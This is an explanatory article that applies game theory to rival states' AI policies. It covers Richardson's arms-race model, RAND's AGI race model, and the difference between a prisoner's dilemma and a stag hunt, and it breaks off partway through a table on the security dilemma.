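# Strategic complementarity between rival states' AI policies

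## What strategic complements and substitutes are

Strategic complementarity is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two players' choices are strategic complements if, when one does more of something, the other gains more from doing more of it too. They are strategic substitutes if the other then gains less from doing more. One government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) can change a rival's incentives in either way. If one government increases its budget for AI computing, its rival may have more reason to increase its own (complements) or less reason (substitutes).

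Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China. AI policy covers public spending on research and computing, the regulation of developers, export controls on chips, military use, and what governments reveal, or make companies reveal, about capabilities and accidents. If its rival does the same in response, a government gains less ground by speeding up than it planned and loses less by slowing down than it feared.

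"Strategic complements" does not mean plans that fit together, as "complementary" does in ordinary speech. If two governments split a research programme so that each can drop what the other covers, their plans are complementary in the everyday sense, but their efforts are strategic substitutes because more by one leads to less by the other. If two governments each build cyber weapons because the other does, their efforts are strategic complements, even though their plans do not fit together and both may end up worse off.

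### Best response and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most tasks) or pause, and examines at what costs each pair of choices is an equilibrium. Both states can be stuck in an equilibrium that both dislike.

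The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which appeared in its journal version in 1985. They were studying firms, and their question was whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers what a rival earns from a little more aggression of its own. Economists call the general condition for complements "increasing differences":

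u(A, R) − u(a, R) > u(A, r) − u(a, r)

Two states' actions are strategic complements when each state gains more from stepping up if its rival has stepped up, and strategic substitutes when it gains less. Suppose a new computing programme is worth 3 to a state while its rival spends little. The two states' programmes are complements if that value rises to 5 once the rival spends heavily, and substitutes if it falls to 1.

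The condition compares two gains, either of which may be negative. In the first example, the state builds the programme in both cases, so the rival's spending strengthens its motive without changing its choice. The prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, can have this form. Complementarity changes behaviour when a state chooses how much to do, as with a budget, or when the rival's step turns a loss from acting into a gain.

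The type of action also does not determine whether actions are complements or substitutes. Economists often treat price competition as a case of complements and quantity competition as a case of substitutes, but Bulow and colleagues showed that each can be either, depending on the shape of demand. Similarly, how a government will respond to a rival's AI export controls or subsidies depends on its own payoffs and cannot be inferred from the type of policy alone.

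### A linear example

Let a1 and a2 be the effort that two states put into AI, and suppose that each chooses its best response by a simple rule:

a1 = b1 + m·a2

a2 = b2 + m·a1

The terms b1 and b2 stand for the effort each state would make for domestic reasons, such as growth or prestige, if the other made none. The slope of the response, m, is how much effort a state adds when its rival adds one unit. The two states' efforts are strategic complements if m is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

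Suppose b1 rises by one unit, perhaps because a new government in the first state is keener on AI. If m = 0.5, the first state adds 1, the second responds by adding 0.5, the first then adds 0.25, and so on, for a total increase of 2. In general, total effort rises by 1/(1 − m), with the first state's effort rising by 1/(1 − m²) and the second's by m/(1 − m²).

| Slope m | First state's effort | Second state's effort | Total effort | First state's lead |
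|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +5.26 | +4.74 | +10 | +0.53 |
| 0.5 | +1.33 | +0.67 | +2 | +0.67 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.5 | +1.33 | −0.67 | +0.67 | +2 |

The last column shows that a government trying to pull ahead gains little when the two states' policies are strong complements. At a slope of 0.9, the two states together spend ten more units, but the first state's lead grows by only about half a unit. With substitutes, the same initial increase widens the lead by two units because the rival spends less in response.

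In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) derived the same multiplier in a more general game, to explain how small shocks can produce large slumps in an economy. They proved that the total response exceeds the first mover's own if and only if the players' actions are strategic complements.

The same arithmetic applies to decreases. If b1 falls by one unit, every sign in the table flips, and at a slope of 0.9 total effort drops by ten. A domestic reason for restraint in one country, such as a serious accident that turns voters against haste, would then slow both countries. This assumes that a government can see its rival's cuts and responds to them as readily as to increases. The equations build in that symmetry, so they provide no evidence for it.

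### When the process runs away

As m approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. At m = 1, each response is as large as the step that prompted it, so the responses continue indefinitely, and above 1, each response is larger than the one before.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races in this way. In his model x and y are the armaments of two nations, and each changes over time:

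dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own, and g and h measure its standing grievances. When armaments stop changing, the first equation becomes x = (k/α)y + g/α, which is the linear example with m = k/α. The balance is stable if αβ is greater than kl, or equivalently if the product of the two slopes is less than 1. One nation can therefore react more than one for one without a runaway arms race if the other reacts weakly enough.

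Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that yearly growth was close to 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeded £195 million. Reaction outweighed fatigue, so the balance was unstable. The 1909 total was just above the tipping point, and by the same equation a total below £195 million would have shrunk. Richardson concluded from the model that two contented nations with no aggressive aims can still arm without limit if they react strongly enough, and he thought that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

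The fit is impressive but rests on four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that budgets can also grow exponentially for purely internal reasons, such as pressure from a military industry. He reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind in particular rivals' spending over time. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seemed to break down. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, used global data for 1960 to 1999 and estimated that an initial rise in one country's spending more than doubles, both there and in the neighbouring country. In the linear example, the first state's own step doubles when the slope is about 0.7. The two findings are compatible, since the average reaction across many neighbourhoods can be strong while single pairs behave erratically.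 The average may therefore be a poor guide to the United States and China, which are a single pair.

The runaway case may also not fully apply to AI. Richardson tried a variant in which each nation reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the rival's total, and that version is always stable. He rejected it as a full account because arms races do occur, but a government that cares mainly about how many months it is ahead or behind may behave this way. Budgets and chip supplies are also limited, so a response curve that is steep in its middle range must flatten somewhere. Such a curve can have two stable equilibria, one at low effort and one at high effort, though Cooper and John showed that this requires a slope of at least 1 somewhere along the curve. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole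 as an arms race, because AI is a technology with broad uses rather than a weapon, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications.

Stability in Richardson's sense means only that armaments settle at a steady level. It differs from strategic stability, in which neither state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to start a build-up. Two states can stop adding to their arsenals while each still has an incentive to strike first.

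### Whether the rival's step hurts or helps

The slope of the response says how a state reacts to its rival's step. Whether the step leaves the state better or worse off is a separate matter, which economists call the externality. A payoff function that produces the linear example makes the separation plain:

u1 = b1·a1 + m·a1·a2 − ½a1² + c·a2

The last term is how much the rival's effort helps or hurts the first state regardless of what the first state does. The first state can't control a2, so its best response is b1 + m·a2 whatever the size or sign of c.

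The externality determines whether both sides do too much or too little of something in equilibrium. They do too much of it if each side's action harms the other, in which case both would gain from a joint cut, and too little if each side's action helps the other. The table below combines the two distinctions, with one AI policy as an example in each cell. Any of these policies could belong in a different cell under different circumstances.

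| | Rival's step hurts | Rival's step helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | Loosening safety rules to gain speed | Disclosing serious AI accidents |
| **Substitutes** | Subsidising AI exports to third countries | Publishing safety research that both can use |

When one country loosens its rules, caution looks like a bigger disadvantage to the other, and the risks they share increase. Disclosure is a complement if a government dislikes being the only one to reveal its failures, and minds less once its rival does the same. A state gains less from subsidising exports when its rival's companies have already captured more of the foreign market. Published safety research encourages free-riding because a state gains less from paying for results that its rival has already made public.

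The first of the four placements has the most direct support, but only for one country, and complementarity requires a response from both. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents a view shared by Republicans and Democrats in Washington that regulation must not hamper America's ability to outcompete China. China's internal deliberations are opaque, according to the same article, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules.

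Whether an action belongs in the harmful or helpful column depends partly on wording. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, show that counting an action as "less" instead of "more" turns a harmful externality into a helpful one without changing the incentives. If loosening rules is a harmful complement, tightening them is a helpful complement. Both belong in the complements row, so the same mechanism can spread either racing or restraint.

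Under complements, a state can also gain from a small unilateral step towards cooperation. At an equilibrium, the state has already chosen its best level of effort, so a slight cut does it almost no harm, while the rival's cut in response brings a real benefit. Under substitutes, the rival responds by increasing its harmful effort, which leaves the state that moved first worse off.

Potters and Suetens tested whether people behave accordingly. Fixed pairs played a game repeatedly for a known number of rounds. The complements and substitutes versions had the same equilibrium, payoff from full cooperation and reward for cheating. They differed only in whether a player's best response rose or fell with the partner's choice, with a slope of about 0.3 or −0.3. Pairs cooperated significantly more under complements, mainly because even pairs that never reached full cooperation tended to choose more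 cooperatively. A later experiment, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), found more cooperation in the first round under substitutes, where being the only cooperator is less risky. Players then followed a partner's cooperative moves more readily under complements, and the early difference disappeared. So complementarity seems to help restraint spread once someone has begun, but to make beginning riskier. It is unknown how far this carries over from laboratory subjects to governments.

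### Treating a state as one player

The analysis so far treats each state as a single actor with one payoff, which is a simplification. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the existing race to AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks) is mainly between companies based in the United States. If that is right, some of the effort that looks like an American response to China belongs in b1 and has nothing to do with m. Critics of Richardson made the same objection to explanations of military spending. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) offers a fuller model, with several levels inside each nation and delays between noticing a gap and adding the capacity to fill it. With such delays, a government may be responding to a step its rival took some time ago.

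A state also responds to what it believes its rival is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China's public statements and behavior do not obviously show it trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel it has to try if the idea of a race takes hold. The United States would then have increased its effort first, in response to a Chinese effort that did not yet exist, and China's response would make the original belief true.

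## Which payoffs make racing the best answer to racing

A state deciding whether to race has to compare four outcomes: both states race, neither does, it races alone, or its rival races alone. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) puts these outcomes into a small table that can produce three different games. The paper is about armed conflict, where the aggressive choice might be an act of war or a weapons build-up, but the table also fits AI. Each entry is the payoff to one state.

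| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State races** | h − c | h |
| **State holds back** | −d | 0 |

If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of zero. If a state races while its rival holds back, its payoff is h, which Baliga and Sjöström call the state's hostility. h is negative if racing alone would do the state more harm than good. A rival's racing lowers the state's payoff by c if the state also races, and by d if it holds back.

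A state's gain from racing, the top entry minus the bottom one, is h when the rival holds back and h + d − c when the rival races. Racing is therefore the best answer to racing when h is greater than c − d. Racing is a strategic complement when d is greater than c, that is, when a racing rival does more damage to a state that holds back than to one that also races.

| Game | Condition | Best answer to racing | Best answer to restraint |
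|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | h above both 0 and c − d | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | h between c − d and 0 | Race | Hold back |
| Chicken | h between 0 and c − d | Hold back | Race |
| No reason to race | h below both 0 and c − d | Hold back | Hold back |

Suppose that c is 3 and d is 5. With h = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains 1 by racing against a restrained rival, and against a racing rival it loses 2 by racing but 5 by holding back. With h = −0.5, it is a stag hunt, because a state loses 0.5 by racing alone, but against a racing rival it loses 3.5 by racing and 5 by holding back. With h = −3, the state holds back whatever its rival does. Chicken requires c to be larger than d. If c is 5, d is 3 and h is 1, a state gains 1 by racing alone, but against a racing rival it loses 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

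Strictly, a prisoner's dilemma also requires h to be less than c. Otherwise both states would rather race together than hold back together, a case game theorists call deadlock.

Policy advice depends heavily on which game the states are playing. In a stag hunt, toughness frightens the rival into being tough as well, while in chicken it makes the rival back down. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who notes that people often describe the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter planned aggression.

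### RAND's model of an AGI race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written at the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) fill the same four cells with quantities specific to AGI. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, whether to keep a baseline approach or accelerate by shifting resources away from risk mitigation. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later, so the first-mover advantage is A − B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5.

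If either country races, both suffer a shared harm, K, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and instability between great powers. Abraham and colleagues write it as c, but this report uses K because c has another meaning in the first table. K can be thought of as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do.

A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Against a racing rival, it raises its chance from x to 0.5. The improvement is the same in both cases, and so is its value, the reward for racing:

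R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The shared loss K reduces the gain from racing only if the rival is holding back. In that case, a country that races creates the danger, so its gain is R − K. If the rival is already racing, both countries will bear K anyway, so the gain from racing is R.

Racing is thus worth K more against a racer than against a restrained rival, so it is a strategic complement for any positive K. This follows from the assumption that a single racer imposes the whole shared cost. Once the rival has started racing, a country's caution does not make it safer and only lowers its chance of being first.

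The game is a prisoner's dilemma if R is greater than K, and a stag hunt if K is greater than R. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, then R = 1.6. The table shows one country's payoffs for two values of K, and for a third case in which two racers cause more harm than one.

| | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 1, or 3 if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races alone | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Holds back alone | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
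| Both race | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from racing against restraint | +0.6 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Gain from racing against racing | +1.6 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

People who argue over which game describes the race mostly argue about A, B and K, but x matters just as much. If haste barely helps, so that x is 0.45, R falls to 0.4 and even K = 1 produces a stag hunt. If haste helps a great deal, so that x is 0.1, R rises to 3.2 and K = 3 produces a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste might not help if it causes minor accidents and a public backlash then stalls development.

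### When two racers are more dangerous than one

The last column of the table departs from RAND's model. Abraham and colleagues say future work could change the one-racer assumption, but they do not work out the result. Let K2 be the shared cost if both countries race, and K the cost if only one does. The gain from racing against restraint is R − K, but against a racing rival it becomes R − (K2 − K), because the second racer adds danger of its own. Racing remains a complement as long as K2 is less than 2K, and becomes a substitute once K2 exceeds 2K.

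In the original model, chicken can arise only if K is negative, meaning that haste makes the world safer, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible. (Their appendix suggests that chicken could also arise if restraint made a country more likely to be first and being second had the higher payoff, but R is then positive again, and racing is still the best answer to racing.) With K2 in the model, chicken requires only that a second racer add a lot of danger.

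Suppose each racer has an independent 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe. If both race, the chance that at least one causes it is 36%. The second racer therefore adds 16 percentage points of risk, less than the 20 added by the first, so racing is still a complement. Racing would become a substitute only if each side's haste made the other's more dangerous, for instance if a close race left neither side time to test its systems.

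Complementarity alone does not make a country race, however. If K is 3, independent risks of this kind give a K2 of 5.4. The second racer adds 2.4 to the danger and gains only 1.6, so it does better to hold back even though its rival is racing. Racing is the better response to a racing rival when the danger a country adds by joining the race is smaller than R. In RAND's original model the added danger is zero, so this condition always holds.

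### Why a stag hunt can still end in a race

In the stag hunt with K = 3, each country gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if both race. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and both countries prefer joint restraint. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets only 1.4.

If the rival holds back with probability p, racing has an expected payoff of 3 + 1.6p and restraint has an expected payoff of 1.4 + 4.6p. Restraint is better only if p is greater than R/K, or 0.53. A country that has no idea what its rival will do, and puts the odds at fifty-fifty, expects 3.8 from racing and 3.7 from restraint, so it races.

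Game theorists call the equilibrium that wins this fifty-fifty comparison risk-dominant. In Baliga and Sjöström's stag hunt, joint racing is risk-dominant if the two states' hostility levels add up to more than c − d, and joint restraint is if they add up to less. In the RAND example, joint racing is risk-dominant if K is less than 2R, which is 3.2. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if K is below 1.6, the safer choice if K is between 1.6 and 3.2, and the riskier choice if K is higher.

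Some theory supports using risk dominance as a prediction. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, Carlsson and van Damme showed that players who see the payoffs with a little noise coordinate on the risk-dominant outcome as the noise vanishes. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that this result applies to most conflicts, because a government may be very unsure of what its rival wants.

Two states that are racing may therefore be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and their behaviour alone doesn't reveal which. The games differ in what each state would do if it were certain that the other was holding back, and outsiders can rarely observe that.

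### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States must win the race to superintelligence. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it, he argues, will also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good. A state that broke an agreement could gain a decisive advantage before its rival caught up.

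He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither side could have overturned the balance with a secret crash programme. Agreements to disarm almost completely, or to disarm while technology is changing quickly, are less stable because a little cheating can bring a large advantage. He puts AI in this group.

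Aschenbrenner does not use the term "prisoner's dilemma" in the chapter, but others do. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that, without intervention, AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma in which reckless acceleration dominates. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. When Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, conditions for cooperation can appear. The equivalent change in RAND's model is K rising above R.

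In a bleaker version of the argument, K is very large. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. Everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, so it is rational for each government to ignore the risk.

That is correct when the rival is already racing. The shared cost then cancels out in RAND's model too, and the gain from racing is R however large K becomes. The cost does not cancel out when the rival is holding back, because the state that starts racing creates a new danger. If K is larger than R, a government that expects restraint does better to hold back, even if it cares only about itself. So the suicide region may be a real trap, but it can be a stag hunt, in which two governments race because each expects the other to. It is a prisoner's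 dilemma only if losing is so much worse than winning that R exceeds the whole cost of a likely catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a market above a critical size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A few governments, however, may find it easier to coordinate than many firms do.

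The usual case for racing also assumes that a rival is racing or is likely to, which a prisoner's dilemma would not require. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this among the beliefs someone must hold to think that the United States should race, since without such a rival there is no urgency. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a state should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Someone who would call off the race if China were verifiably not in it is describing a stag hunt. In a single sentence, Aschenbrenner cites both the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on that incentive as reasons for a breakout. The incentive by itself gives a prisoner's dilemma, while the fear matters mainly in a stag hunt.

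The same distinction applies to the advice in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should avoid provoking a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race whether or not the United States provoked it.

### How much better it is to be first

The prisoner's dilemma reading requires a large gap between A and B. Aschenbrenner argues for one by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and lost 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI researchers would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He expects the leader to be able to destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines, infiltrating its forces with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining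 missiles.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt this. A state can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. Miniature drones sent to disable launchers would probably miss some, leaving potentially dozens of warheads for retaliation. The leader would also have to finish before its rival noticed and intervened. If that is right, coming second would be a serious setback that a nuclear power could survive, so B would be much closer to A. With A = 10 and B = 8, for example, R is only 0.4, and a modest shared risk is enough to make the game a stag hunt.

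Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, also see a stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, but they base it on the kind of good that AI is. One country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, since anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes. But an owner can keep others out, as OpenAI did when it excluded Chinese users. Babic and Wong say that some economists call situations with such goods stag hunts. The "stag" here is the gain from shared commercial development and from jointly preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

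Their conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the type of good AI is. B could be high because many countries can use the same model, but the leader can also choose to keep B low by excluding users, as an American company does in their own example. They assign no payoffs that would show which effect is stronger. They also focus mainly on commerce, while Aschenbrenner focuses on military power, and a country could gain a great deal from a rival's consumer AI and still fear that rival's weapons.

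Their contrast between a race and a stag hunt has a further problem. They illustrate a race with the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. As they describe it, each driver should swerve if the other keeps going and keep going if the other swerves. This is a game of chicken, in which racing is a bad answer to racing. Even if AI isn't a game of chicken, it could still be a prisoner's dilemma.

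### Whether the danger grows with the prize

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) is the most direct challenge to the prisoner's dilemma. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It then argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. It calls the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

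Their reasoning on loss of control connects A and K. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The advantage therefore depends on a very fast leap in capability, which also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If a system could overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers, losing control of it would endanger the state that built it. They add that a rival might go to war to stop the project, and that whoever controlled the AI could overpower the institutions of their own country.

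RAND's model treats K as independent of A and B, though Abraham and colleagues name this as another assumption that could change. If K instead grows in proportion to A − B, the size of the prize no longer affects whether the game is a stag hunt. It is one if K is more than (0.5 − x) of the gap between A and B, or one fifth of the gap when x is 0.3. If the harm from a catastrophe equaled the whole gap, its probability would have to exceed 20% for the game to be a stag hunt. If the harm were ten times the gap, the probability would only have to exceed 2%.

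Katzke and Futerman show that the danger rises with the prize, but not that it rises enough to make racing the wrong choice. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a supporter of racing who is confident in the available safety techniques can accept their whole argument about severity and still conclude that K is less than R.

Some dangers of racing also fall more heavily on the racer than on its rival. Suppose that racing carries an expected private harm of 2, perhaps because the AI project would concentrate power at home. The state suffers this harm whether or not its rival races, and since it is larger than R = 1.6, the state should hold back in either case. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish country. But governments may not count the same things as harms. Katzke and Futerman stress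 that concentrated power would threaten American democracy, while a ruling party that already holds most power may regard it as a benefit.

Racing could also reduce the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If that period is more dangerous, a state might lower the total risk by getting through it quickly. K would then be small or negative, and if it were negative, both states would prefer joint racing to joint restraint.

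Trust dilemmas vary widely in how much trust a state needs before restraint is its best choice. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative table, joint restraint pays each state 10 and joint racing pays each 1. As printed, the table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races against it, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If those two numbers are the wrong way round, the table matches the game in their text, and a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one in nine.

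Elsewhere they give an example that requires far more confidence in the rival's restraint. The United States believes its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad. It therefore builds, even though it is 80% sure that China would hold back. It would need to be more than 90% sure to hold back itself. Katzke and Futerman's confidence that cooperation is achievable depends on checks that could provide this much assurance.

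### How much risk is enough

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out a threshold for the risk directly. In the post's model, each state either builds superintelligence or pauses, and nothing happens if both pause. A state that builds alone wins W if its AI is aligned, meaning that the AI reliably does what its developers intend. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe of size D. If q is the probability of catastrophe, building against a paused rival is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, once

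q > W / (W + D)

The formula gives a threshold of 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. He pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to retaliate.

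Some people do value winning that highly. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader objects that a winner might control vast resources far into the future, which would make W as large as D. The reader adds that ageing leaders might hope superintelligence would extend their lives. The author answers that life extension probably plays little part in government decisions, though it may influence the heads of AI companies.

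The threshold does not depend on the payoff from losing. Fear of coming second, however strong, gives a state no reason to break a pause that its rival is keeping, because nobody comes second under a joint pause. In RAND's model, by contrast, a worse second place raises R and can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because countries that show restraint still develop AGI, only more slowly, and one of them still loses. Fear of losing is therefore a stronger objection to an agreement on slower, safer development than to a complete halt, provided that each side can see that the other has stopped.

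The more a state fears losing, the more assurance it needs that its rival will pause. Take W = 1, D = 9 and q = 0.2. If losing costs 1, a state should pause when it thinks its rival has more than a 44% chance of pausing. If losing costs 9, as much as catastrophe, the threshold rises to 80%. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but building is the safer choice in the second.

A government's behaviour depends on the risk that its decision-makers perceive. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have each put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech. These statements don't show how either government weighs that risk against the value of winning, and joint restraint requires both to judge the risk high enough. If Washington acts as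 if K were 1 while Beijing believes it is 3, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing's best answer is then to race as well, even though it would have preferred joint restraint.

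## How mistrust turns into escalation

The games in the last section assume that each state knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but real governments have to guess. So two governments that both prefer joint restraint can still race, because neither can rule out that the other is determined to win.

### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) as a stag hunt between states that have nobody to enforce their promises. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping before 1914 could also raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

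Jervis thinks the dilemma is driven most strongly by the loss a state suffers if its rival arms and it doesn't, which is d in Baliga and Sjöström's payoff table. American officials disagreed about the size of that loss when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". A government can wait to see what its rival does only if it could withstand coming second. Otherwise it has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

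Leaders who overlook the dilemma make it worse. A government that considers its own arms obviously defensive will conclude that only an aggressor could object to them. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a merely frightened Soviet leader would have looked like one planning an attack.

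Planners can also leave mutual restraint out of the options they compare. In 1903 a British officer considered what would happen if Britain built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia built one, and if both did. He favoured building. Jervis points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

A government alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressive rival for a frightened one. British leaders in the 1930s tended to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War. Jervis argues that governments can more easily tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one when defensive weapons differ visibly from offensive ones. The models that follow assume that governments cannot tell the two kinds of weapons apart.

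### Fear of the other side's fear

A man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could come to violence this way, with a small initial danger growing as each feared the other's fear.

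Schelling first concluded that fear of the other side's fear would not by itself lead to an attack. In the version of his model that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), each side has a fixed chance of attacking irrationally, and both sides know these chances. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim −0.5. A side should then strike first only if the chance of an irrational attack by the other is above 50%. If both chances are 20%, neither side chooses to attack, and if both are 80%, both do. When both chances are below 50%, thinking about the other's fear doesn't change the decision, because each side can work out that the other has no reason to strike.

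Fear can grow gradually if it changes the chance of an attack. Schelling's main example is an imperfect warning system. A state that becomes more worried makes its system more sensitive, which means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. Its rival then faces a greater danger of being attacked by mistake, and makes its own system more sensitive too.

Baliga and Sjöström found that fear can also grow without faulty equipment. In their models, each government knows its own aims but not its rival's, and the rival could have any of a wide range of attitudes.

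### The chain of fear and the chain of trust

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 model, a state's hostility, h, is what it gains by racing against a restrained rival. Each possible value of h is called a type. If a state thinks its rival will race with probability p, its gain from racing is

h + (d − c)p

States with h above 0 race regardless of what they expect their rival to do, and those with h below −(d − c) always hold back. States in between want to do what they expect their rival to do.

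Suppose that d − c is 0.9 and that each state's h is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 0.1. About 9% of types are unconditional racers. A state with an h of −0.05 would rather hold back, but a 9% chance of meeting a racer adds 0.08 to its gain from racing, so it races in self-defence. All types with an h above −0.08 do the same, which brings the share of racers to 17%. At that share, types with an h down to −0.15 also race, which raises the total to 23%, and each further round draws in less hostile types.

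Trust builds through a similar chain. Another 9% of types, those below −0.9, hold back unconditionally, so even the most pessimistic government knows that its rival will race with a probability of at most 91%. This reassures types just above −0.9 enough that they hold back too, which lowers the maximum to 83%. Repeating the reasoning lowers it to 77%, and so on. Both chains converge on a 50% probability that the rival will race.

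The general result comes from finding the type x that is indifferent between racing and restraint. All types above x race, so if the most hostile possible type is u, the rival races with probability (u − x)/(1 + u). Setting x plus 0.9 times this probability equal to zero gives

x = −0.9u/(0.1 + u)

| Most hostile type, u | Unconditional racers | Cutoff, x | Types that race | Chance that both states hold back |
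|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | −0.30 | 33% | 44% |
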